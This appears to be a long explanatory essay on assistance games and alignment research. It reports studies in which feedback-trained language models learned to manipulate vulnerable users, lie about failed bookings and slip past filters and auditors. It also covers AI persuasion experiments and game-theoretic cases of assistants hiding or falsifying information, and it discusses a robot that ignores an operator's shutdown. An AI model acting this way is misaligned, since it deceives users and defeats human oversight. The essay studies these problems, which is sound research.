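Training can produce behaviour like that in the imaginary example of Bob. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Earlier safety training had made the model behave well in almost all the test conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training on the ratings.

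The model learned different tactics in four settings. When users in therapy-style conversations wanted to take drugs or commit violence, it encouraged them. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. It agreed with extreme political views. When users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking for the first time, it left out the bad consequences and greatly increased the chance they would go ahead.

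The last setting is the closest to Bob's. The simulated users who took the harmful action enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model could earn better ratings by first influencing them to take it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. In the therapy setting, the users already wanted to do the harmful thing, so those results are closer to the flattery seen in deployed chatbots than to a change in preferences.

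In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2 per cent of users susceptible, so that harmful encouragement could win their approval. The background descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. An auditor who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no susceptible user.

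Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, but those tests often missed the problem. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original.

The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Williams and colleagues tried four versions, and none was clearly best. Filtering often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying about successful bookings to steering users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

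They also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even when it planned to deceive the user. They warn that such reasoning may not show what caused the answer. Still, a model may have learned to manipulate people even if it says it aims to serve their interests.

Williams and colleagues did not use real users in their experiments. To support their results, they cite another team's finding that RLHF can teach models to mislead human raters on factual and coding questions. Their main experiments rewarded only one or two turns of conversation, and training became unstable when they tried up to ten, so they did not test the gradual influence that the theory predicts from machines that plan far ahead.

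### How well AI can persuade real people

Such influence matters more if people are easy to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants discussed UK policies by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, AI models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 raised agreement by about 13 points. Elite debaters raised it by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7.

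Among people who had opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. In another experiment, the AI and canvassers from a fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

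The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could rarely tell which persuaders had made things up.

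When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but these participants had talked to the AI for a median of 14 minutes, and an assistant that someone uses every day has many chances to renew the effect.

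The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, so their results show what it can do when asked. Williams and colleagues showed that training can produce influence that nobody requested. Changing someone's opinion about a policy is also a smaller matter than changing what they want from life. The opinion may change because the person has a new belief about the facts, though Carroll and colleagues' $\theta$ would include that belief too.

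### Preferences about how preferences change

Russell accepts that his proposal has this gap. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he notes that researchers have extended the assistance game to groups and to people who act irrationally or do not know their own preferences. He lists the plasticity of preferences (their capacity to change) among the open problems. It raises the philosophical question of how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change over time, and the practical question of how to avoid giving AI systems an incentive to change people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. In a July 2024 talk, Russell called plasticity "one of the major philosophical problems" for assistance games and said that researchers were making some progress towards understanding it.

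People often have views about how they want to change, and a machine could take these into account. Russell's definition of preferences as rankings of whole futures allows for this. Someone can rank a future in which a machine manipulated her below one in which she changed her mind after reading good evidence, even if she holds the same opinions in both. The model that Carroll and colleagues use represents such views only indirectly, and they suggest that later versions could let people rate the change from one $\theta$ to another.

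Adding a rating for the change would not be enough if the machine could trade it against later gains. Suppose the original Bob gives an extra −500 to becoming a conspiracy theorist. For plans of up to seven steps, the real-time objective would then favour leaving him alone. Over eight steps, it would favour influencing him, which would total 100, compared with 80 for doing nothing. Bob could ask for an absolute ban on changing his views in this way. But an altered Bob could ask for a ban on changing them back, and designers would again have to decide which request to honour.

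The same conflict can arise without manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. If the assistant always obeyed the first instruction, she could never change her mind, but if it always obeyed the latest, planning ahead against temptation would be useless.

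### Acceptable behaviour instead of optimal behaviour

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of optimal behaviour can resolve these conflicts, and suggest looking for acceptable behaviour instead. They point out that people manage to help friends and relatives whose wishes change, without a theory of which wishes should count. People also make collective decisions despite mathematical proofs that no method of combining preferences meets every reasonable requirement. How to train a machine to make such compromises remains an open question.

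Russell wants to give machines a mathematical problem whose solution is guaranteed to make people happy, no matter how well the machine solves it. That guarantee would be weaker if there is no correct way to score changes in preferences. Designers would have to pick a rule that is wrong in some cases, and a more capable machine would be better at finding those cases.

Deciding what behaviour is acceptable requires less agreement. An assistant could answer Bob's questions about conspiracy theories accurately but never choose material to change how he would rate it. Such a rule is closer to the role-based standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose than to an objective for a machine to maximise. People would still have to decide whether the standard for a personal trainer allowed a machine in that role to nudge Diana off the couch.

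## Can assistance games be solved at a useful scale?

An assistance game can replace RLHF only if engineers can solve it, which means finding a good policy for the assistant in a game as complex as a real task. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier studies used small grid worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Their 2025 study, which Russell and Dragan co-wrote, is the main evidence that much larger games can be solved.

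### Two obstacles

The first obstacle is planning under uncertainty. A robot that doesn't know the human's goal has to plan for everything the human might reveal about it, instead of making one good plan for a known goal. Suppose the human has one of ten goals and chooses one of ten actions, and the robot then chooses one of ten responses. A plan for the human assigns an action to each goal, and a plan for the robot assigns a response to each action. A single round therefore has $10^{10} \times 10^{10} = 10^{20}$ possible pairs of plans.

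Some methods avoid checking every pair of policies, but none is fast for every game. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) points out that finding the best pair is NEXP-hard when each player sees only part of the world. In the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the game.

Researchers can simplify the problem by fixing how the human behaves and looking only for the assistant's best response. This is still intractable in general, and it creates the second obstacle, which is that researchers need an accurate model of how a person with a given goal acts and reacts. An assistant trained with a poor model could misunderstand real people. RLHF needs people's ratings but doesn't need a model of how their goals shape their behavior.

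### A building game with a hidden blueprint

Laidlaw and colleagues built a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A human player can see the blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to help build the house without seeing it. Both can move, place blocks and break them in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, with ten types of block including air. A correct block earns both players 1 point, and a mistake loses them 1. The blueprint is the hidden parameter $\theta$, which has over $10^{400}$ possible values.

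The assistant can help with some jobs while knowing little about the blueprint. For example, once the human has marked the outline of a foundation, the assistant can dig out the middle. It needs much more information to add decorations.

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers also use for RLHF. PPO easily learned to build a house when it had the blueprint, but with the blueprint hidden it learned to do almost nothing. If the assistant is right with probability $p$, placing a block is worth $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points on average, which is positive only if $p$ is above one half. Early in training its guesses are usually wrong, so it most readily learns to leave blocks alone. The reward is also noisy, because it includes the human's points and even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point.

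Two changes helped slightly. The researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, and they added a training term that encouraged correct blocks. They warned that the first change could be dangerous because the assistant might prevent the human from acting in order to do the work itself.

| Assistant, playing with a simulated human | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
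|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with the best set of changes | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

### Four predictions and a tree search

AssistanceZero, the algorithm in the last row, separates predicting the blueprint from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go better than any human. A neural network reads the history of play and predicts four things:

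- which actions are worth considering;
- how much reward is still to come;
- which type of block the blueprint has at each position;
- what the human will do next.

A tree search then tries out sequences of actions in simulation and picks the most promising. AlphaZero can search this way because the rules of chess determine the result of every move. In an assistance game, the result depends on the human's next action and on $\theta$, so the search relies on the network's predictions of both. It estimates the reward for a step as

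$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h'),$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ is the history after the step. Because $h'$ includes the human's simulated action, the search revises its beliefs about the blueprint as it looks ahead. It can therefore find that waiting to see the human's next block is worthwhile.

After each batch of games, the researchers train the network on what happened, including the true blueprint, which the assistant could not see during play.

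The network gives ten probabilities for each of the grid's 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers in total, instead of listing $10^{400}$ blueprints. This is enough to estimate rewards because the game scores each block separately. Everyday preferences may not separate this way, since the value of one thing often depends on another.

The trained network did equally well when the researchers switched off the search for testing. Its advantage over PPO therefore comes from how it learned and does not require extra computation during use.

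### Modelling the builder from 18 episodes

To model the human player, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 episodes in which five people built houses from a blueprint. In half of them, an experienced player who could not see the blueprint acted as the assistant. Because the researchers had given the builders the blueprint, they knew the goal and only had to learn how people pursued it. This avoided the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

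They compared models trained by reinforcement learning to build well, models trained to imitate the recordings, and models that combined imitation with a tree search for good actions.

| Model of the builder | Error in predicting people's actions (lower is better) | House completed after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.2 | 79% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 9% | 71% |
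| Imitation with search | 2.0 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The model trained by reinforcement learning built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. The imitation model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors added up and it fell behind. The combined model came close to people on both measures, and the researchers used it to train their final assistant.

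### How much the assistant helped

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with one they trained the way companies begin training language models. They pretrained a network on 10,000 simulated episodes with the blueprints removed, then fine-tuned it to imitate the experienced human assistant. In games with the simulated human, the imitation-trained assistant built about 3 per cent of the house and saved the human about 4 actions. The AssistanceZero assistant built 26 per cent and saved about 65 of 245 actions.

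Sixteen people then each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of three assistants. They rated the helpfulness of the AssistanceZero assistant at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained one and 4.0 for a human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

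The study had no full RLHF baseline, so it does not establish that assistance games produce better assistants than RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that the Minecraft equivalent of rating a chatbot's single replies would be comparing single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and a rater could hardly tell whether stepping left was more helpful than stepping up. They add that supervised fine-tuning alone often brings language models close to the results of RLHF.

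That defence is weaker in Minecraft, where the fine-tuning data came from only nine episodes with a human assistant, whereas AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated human in any number of games. Some of its advantage may come from this practice, and a method with the same practice but a different objective might have done well too.

The experiment also tests only part of Russell's proposal. The assistant was uncertain about the goal and learned about it while acting, as he wants. But the game had no off switch, the players could not talk, and each blueprint stayed the same throughout. The result is good evidence that an uncertain assistant can be useful in a game with a vast number of goals, but it provides little evidence about whether the assistant would defer.

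### A recipe for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a recipe for language models in which a second model plays the user. For tasks that tests cannot check, a written description of the task would serve as $\theta$. The simulated user and the model that judges the finished conversation would both be given the description, while the assistant would see only the conversation.

The judge's knowledge is meant to remove the reward for deception. If the assistant convinces the simulated user that a broken program works, the judge can still give a low score.

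*CollabLLM* had already rewarded replies for their effect on the rest of a simulated conversation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) comes closer to the whole recipe. A language model summarises what users wanted in real conversations from WildChat, a large public collection of chats. A simulated user then pursues each goal for up to five exchanges, and the assistant is trained by reinforcement learning. The judge has access to the user's goal, but the assistant does not. This setup combines the main parts of the recipe in practice, though for conversations much shorter than a long project.

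*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) follows the recipe less closely. It also trains assistants in conversations with simulated users, but it rewards the assistants after each turn. The reward comes either from a judge that reads the conversation so far or from the simulated user. In the second case, the assistant can again earn reward by pleasing a simulated user that has not noticed its mistakes.

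Whichever judge developers use, they still need realistic simulated users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that assistants such as GPT-4o play users badly because their training has made them cooperative and orderly, while real people are often inconsistent. The simulated users' simple, direct requests made the assistant's job easier than it would be with real people.

Developers can instead train a model on the users' side of real conversations. According to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), such models sound natural but are very poor at sticking to the task. Rewarding them for covering the task can make them put everything the assistant needs to know into their first message. If every simulated user who wanted a casual letter said so immediately, the assistant would never learn to ask about style. Laidlaw and colleagues faced a similar choice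 in Minecraft between models that behaved like people and models that pursued the goal.

### What a fast algorithm can guarantee

AssistanceZero has no proof that its policies are close to the best possible. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides such a proof for a simpler game that the players repeat many times. In each round the human sees the current value of $\theta$ and acts, the assistant sees that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The players start without a shared language, so they must learn what each action signals.

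There are exponentially many possible plans, but the problem has diminishing returns, and there are fast approximate methods for problems like this one. The assistant's policy works like a menu that lists one response for each human action, and the human picks the entry that best serves the current goal. Adding an entry never makes the best choice worse, and it usually helps less when the menu is already long.

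Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use them to guarantee at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn, minus a learning loss. If the best pair averaged 0.8 points per round, the guaranteed average would approach 0.51. The total loss grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving the loss per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree on a code beforehand, halving it takes only about four times as many. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game.

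The 63 per cent is a worst-case guarantee, and an assistant may do much better in a particular game. But the guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. The human, like the assistant, has to follow a learning algorithm, which real users will not do. The assistant has to see the reward after every round, so somebody has to measure how well each round went. And $\theta$ may change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits without this last condition, so their algorithms do not cover a machine that changes what people want.

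### Correcting a robot in one round

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, also from July 2026, identifies games that a robot can solve exactly and quickly. In its example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and two blocks are already in place. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only 20 per cent.

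Suppose the robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. A side block then fits both goals, like the cook's sifted flour in the earlier example. Someone who wanted B would place a side block half the time, so seeing one raises the probability of A only to one third. The robot therefore puts its own block on top, which completes B. If the person instead puts a block on top, the robot adds one at the side, which also completes B. In both cases, the robot completes B before the person can correct it.

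A robot can avoid this by assuming that the person chooses actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top, because a block on the side might mislead the robot. So when the person puts a block on the side, the robot infers that they want A and completes the right shape, whatever it believed at first.

The solution works when every goal has its own signal and sending the signal loses nothing. The calculation then takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player. But each goal needs at least one action that no other goal uses, so a game cannot have more goals than human actions. The Minecraft game has about 20,000 actions and $10^{400}$ goals, far too many for this solution.

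The proof also assumes a perfectly rational person, and the tests use only the block example. Someone who wanted B but put a block at the side without thinking would get A. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that such a robot still responds more to people's actions, which gives them more control over the outcome.

### Assistants that hide information

Solving an assistance game does not guarantee that the assistant will be open with the user. Emmons and colleagues, who include Russell, studied games in which each player sees only part of the world. Their first example is a case where the assistance game does better than RLHF. An assistant tries to install CUDA, which works half the time, on a computer with error logging switched off. The user can then run an experiment that is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log she should not run it, so she gets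 0. If the assistant switches logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant in this game therefore reveals its errors, whereas an assistant trained with RLHF can learn to hide them.

Emmons and colleagues found three reasons why the best assistant might hide information from a user whose goal it shares. It never needs to do this if the user plays optimally and the assistant knows nothing that the user cannot see.

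One reason for an assistant to hide information from a user is to pass on what it knows. Suppose a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software. If it cannot send her a message, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. It doesn't need to do this if it can tell her which versions are compatible.

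An assistant may also have reason to mislead a user in order to learn her preferences. Suppose she is choosing between two computers that both have fast CPUs. The assistant could make one appear to have fast GPUs instead, see which she picks, and use her choice when it schedules later jobs for her. If she could state her preferences, the assistant wouldn't need to mislead her for this purpose, but stating all of them takes time.

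The third is to prevent mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two settings. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. From a full manual she would learn which is better and by how much. From a summary she would learn only which is better, so she would value the better setting at 4, the average. If she follows the rule for noisy choices that underlies the Bradley-Terry model, she chooses correctly 98 per cent of the time with the summary. With the manual, she chooses correctly 73 per cent of the time when the difference is small and 99.9 per cent when it is large. She gets an average value of 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant withholds the manual.

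Most people would welcome a shorter list or a summary, and some would object to the false description of the computer. All three behaviours follow from maximising the shared reward. In a simulated game about choosing products, Emmons and colleagues found that the assistant had a stronger incentive to hide information when it knew more that the user did not. More capable assistants will probably know more that their users don't, so larger games may make the problem worse.

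### Helping without working out the goal

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) avoid both obstacles in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* by not inferring the user's goal. They train a coding assistant to increase the user's empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Someone typing routine code has little empowerment, because anyone could predict the next line. The assistant should write that code and stop when the user has a real decision to make.

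To find the stopping point, they take an existing program and ask a language model how likely each continuation is. For text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ so far, they train the assistant on the longest continuation of length $i$ that satisfies

$$-\log \hat{\pi}(x_{n+1}, \dots, x_{n+i} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) < \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold they choose. In their simulated tests, the continuation as a whole had to have a probability above about 80 per cent. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, the first three together have a probability of 85 per cent and all four have 34, so the assistant learns to write three words and stop. The method needs no ratings and no simulated user during training.

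In tests where a language model played the programmer, the share of problems solved was more than twice as high with the best-known version of the assistant as with the strongest alternative. Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to try the assistant alongside an untrained model that could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time. Fourteen preferred the empowering assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained model, and people accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the untrained model's. They also deleted less of the code they had accepted from it.

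Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games, with empowerment standing in for the user's reward. This makes training much easier, but it replaces an unknown $\theta$ with a fixed objective chosen by designers. The assistant leaves decisions to the user because her next step is hard to predict, and the threshold for doing so doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do. That matters little in the competitive programming problems they used, where a user can discard a bad suggestion, but it would matter for an agent that could delete her files.

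## Does the proposal still guide alignment research?

Russell and his collaborators did much of the work on solving assistance games, so their results are weak evidence that other researchers follow his proposal. A proposal can guide a field by giving researchers a problem, methods, or terms and tests, and its influence can differ among these. For example, a researcher can agree with Russell that nobody can write down everything people value and still work only on reward models.

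### The problem researchers want to solve

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* surveys the year of work ending 30 November 2025. The reviewers gathered more than 2,000 links to papers, organisations and posts, kept about 700, and sorted them into more than 70 research agendas. They warn that they are not specialists in most of these areas and spent only about two hours on each entry.

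The reviewers also guessed which basic problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded, using a list Dalrymple drew up in 2023. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website gives the totals, and an agenda can count towards several problems.

| Problem | Agendas that might help |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may fail in new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
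| Human values are hard to specify, and small errors could be catastrophic | 24 |
| A machine with a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or modification | 6 |

About a third of the agendas might help with the difficulty of specifying human values, which is the problem Russell started from. These researchers may not have got the problem from him, since MIRI has long given similar warnings and Wiener gave one in 1960.

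Papers that credit the proposal are better evidence. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper and DeepMind's 2018 reward-modelling agenda both relate their work to the assistance game, so Russell's statement of the problem reached the people who developed RLHF. But authors also cite well-known work to explain a problem they already had.

The two most common problems in the table are about what a network learns in training and whether people can check it. The assistance game assumes that the robot maximises the payoff its designers gave it, so it doesn't directly address either problem.

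### The methods researchers use

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* lists Russell's method as a single agenda, under the entry "Assistance games, assistive agents". The entry describes its aim as formalising how assistants learn about preferences under uncertainty, and building training environments that encourage AI systems to learn what people want. It names five researchers: Joar Skalse, Anca Dragan, Caspar Oesterheld, David Krueger and Russell.

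The entry appears under "black-box safety", which covers ways to understand and control how current models behave. That category also includes mild optimisation, which aims to build AI that settles for a good enough result. The reviewers put guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI under a different heading, for approaches that seek assurances about what a system will do. Russell might dispute this classification, since he offered assistance games as a new foundation for AI and hoped to prove that people would be happy with the result.

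The entry lists five outputs. Two are studies of assistance games, AssistanceZero and the work by Emmons and colleagues on assistants that hide information. A third is Madhava Gaikwad's *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment*. The other two, the empowering coding assistant and an earlier paper, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, deliberately avoid working out what the person wants, so even within this small agenda some researchers have given up the inference at the centre of Russell's proposal.

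| Agenda | Outputs listed |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding, which looks for separate concepts in a network's activity | 44 |
| Control, which seeks useful work from AI that may be trying to subvert safety measures | 22 |
| Adjusting models after pretraining | 16 |
| Written specifications and constitutions | 11 |
| Assistance games | 5 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 5 |
| Mild optimisation | 4 |
| Scientist AI | 2 |

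Assistance games account for about five of the 700 links. About a third of the agendas have five outputs or fewer, so this agenda is small but not unusually so.

The share depends heavily on which work counts. Only two of the five titles mention assistance games, and counting just those would reduce it to 0.3 per cent. Adding the 27 outputs on post-training and written constitutions to the five, on the view that they also carry out Russell's idea, would raise it to 4.6 per cent. The reviewers also missed some work from the period they covered, including *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, an August 2025 paper listed by Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT.

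The review also contains errors. A reader from AE Studio, a company whose work it covers, reported that three outputs in another entry had working links but apparently invented titles, and that a critique listed there did not seem to exist. The entry on assistance games is more reliable, at least for the three papers whose experiments and proofs appear in earlier sections.

The gap in staffing is probably larger than the gap in the number of papers. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff work on adjusting models' outputs through further training, mostly in the post-training teams of AI companies. They give no estimate for assistance games, and the five names are only examples.

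Broader overviews also focus mainly on companies' methods. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that techniques for training safer models and monitoring their outputs improved over the past year, but that their effectiveness is often uncertain. FAR.AI's summary of the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), a meeting of over 300 researchers, mentions control, interpretability, cybersecurity, benchmarks, governance and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). It does not mention assistance games, but a summary that short would leave out most of the 70 agendas.

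### What Russell's research centre publishes

If any organisation still follows the proposal closely, it is probably Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). In its progress report, CHAI (2020) said it was reframing AI around uncertainty about human preferences, and that it would have to persuade other researchers to adopt this model because institutions worldwide were putting massive resources into the standard one.

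Two years later, CHAI (2022) described several extensions of the assistance game. Its researchers had studied robots that obey only partly, people who are unsure of their own preferences, people who give noisy rewards, and the first games with real human players. The report then discussed the harder problem of many people and many machines.

The publication list on CHAI's *Research* page runs to 2023. Four of that year's titles mention RLHF or learning from human feedback, and none mentions assistance games. Russell co-wrote one of the four, on choosing which human teacher to ask for feedback, so a paper about RLHF can still develop his ideas. Percentages calculated from the whole list would be misleading, because it includes unrelated work by CHAI affiliates, such as a model of how public health education affects a parasitic skin disease.

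CHAI's news page shows more recent work, though most items are undated. Apart from prizes, fellowships and a 2022 paper, it lists eight pieces of research or writing.

| Subject | Number |
|---|---|
| When an AI agent should ask for help | 2 |
| How to combine different people's preferences | 2 |
| Reducing flattery in language models | 1 |
| World models that people can guide with language | 1 |
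| A definition of political neutrality for AI | 1 |
| AI and human care | 1 |

None of these announcements mentions assistance games either. Yet Russell has continued to publish on them, co-writing the partially observable off-switch game paper in 2024, the study of assistants that hide information, and AssistanceZero. He also co-wrote the analyses of deception under RLHF and of preferences that machines can change. In his theoretical research since 2023, he has therefore both tested the limits of the original game and tried to make it work.

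Policy has become another large part of his and the centre's work, including his Senate testimony in 2023 and the campaign for red lines in 2025. These activities produce few academic papers, so a publication count would not reflect them.

CHAI also describes its purpose differently in different places. According to the *Research* page, AI systems should be uncertain of their objectives and defer to people for that reason. In the shorter introduction in *Our Research*, CHAI says that "no one knows how to turn 'be good for humanity' into an optimization problem", which is the problem Russell identified. CHAI still promises AI built on "provably beneficial principles" there, but doesn't mention uncertainty, his proposed solution. The omission is weak evidence that CHAI has changed its position, since the introduction is only two paragraphs long and Russell was still defending assistance games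 in 2024.

CHAI remains a meeting place for the field. It invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026), though attending would not show that they accept CHAI's founding idea.

### The dispute over deep learning

In 2023 Nora Belrose wrote that people now widely saw Russell's agenda as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. She cited a review by Rohin Shah and comments by Alex Turner, another alignment researcher.

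Daniel Filan, who has written papers with Russell, checked both links and found that neither supported Belrose's claim. Turner's comments criticised cooperative inverse reinforcement learning but did not call it irrelevant. Shah's review even described a paper that did something similar with deep reinforcement learning. The closest thing Filan could find was a remark that Russell's solution would require a shift in the whole way people do AI. He answered that in 2016, building chatbots out of language models would have required such a shift too, and that this research had grown out of deep learning.

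Shah then joined the discussion and said it made no sense to cite his review for this claim. He explained that the remark about a shift paraphrased Russell and referred to the practice of writing reward functions by hand. RLHF had since changed that practice, and Shah thought this reflected well on Russell.

He divided the problem of building good AI into deciding what a system should do and getting it to do that. Assistance games are an answer to the first part and deep learning is an answer to the second, so researchers can use deep learning to solve assistance games, as Shah and several colleagues at CHAI had done.

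Shah still conceded part of Belrose's argument. He said ChatGPT and its competitors behaved much like the assistants the theory describes, and he counted this as a successful prediction. But he doubted that CHAI's work on the game had done much to cause this, so the research looked less useful in hindsight. He thought getting systems to do what their designers want was the more pressing problem, and he spent most of his time on it. He accepted that he could be described as mildly against work on assistance games.

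When Filan also asked Turner directly, Turner said he was moderately confident that assistance games were mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. Belrose had therefore described Turner's opinion correctly, though her link did not show it. She had misdescribed Shah's. One researcher's opinion does not establish that the view was widespread.

Later work supports Filan and Shah's view that the two approaches are compatible. AssistanceZero used a deep network to play a large assistance game, and others have since trained language models in a similar way on short conversations. But in the last few years companies have built their main assistants by other means, which supports Belrose and Turner if "irrelevant" means that developers could make capable assistants without solving these games.

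Shah's division also helps explain the table of problems. Researchers who think assistants already aim at roughly the right thing will mostly study whether training makes them pursue it reliably. The work on deception under RLHF is a reason to also study whether the aim is right, because the agent in that work hides its errors even when training works perfectly.

### Terms and tests

Researchers still use the vocabulary of assistance games even where they have dropped the method. Ellis and colleagues relate their empowerment method to assistance games, and Lang and colleagues relate RLHF to them. Both groups use the game as a standard for comparing other designs, which does not require solving the game.

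Tests of whether models accept shutdown are a counterpart to the off-switch game. The *Shallow review* lists 20 outputs in a mixed group of evaluations that covers honesty, flattery and shutdown resistance. But shutdown tests measure obedience, whereas the off-switch game is a model of when deferring is worthwhile. A robot that followed Russell's reasoning perfectly would ignore an operator who was more likely to be wrong than it was, and so fail a shutdown test.

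Researchers could test for Russell's kind of deference by telling a model how often its operator had stopped good actions by mistake, then checking whether this changed how readily it deferred. They would learn whether the model deferred because it expected the operator to know better. Developers who want a model to stop in every case, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, would regard any such change as a fault.

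Tests of when an agent should ask for help are closer to the proposal, and two come from CHAI. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Khanh Nguyen, Benjamin Plaut and colleagues built a benchmark in which an agent must decide when to act alone and when to hand control to an expert. In an earlier paper, the same group studied agents that learn the wrong goal in training. For example, a robot might learn to walk to the left-hand door because the exit was always there, and then ignore the exit in a new building. The researchers found that letting an agent ask for help when it was uncertain mostly reduced this problem, though their methods had substantial weaknesses.

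An agent in these tests can ask for help because its surroundings are unfamiliar, even if it has no doubt about what people want. The robot at the door might notice that it is in a building it doesn't know and call an expert. A robot in an assistance game would also call when it knew the building but was unsure whether its owner wanted to leave.
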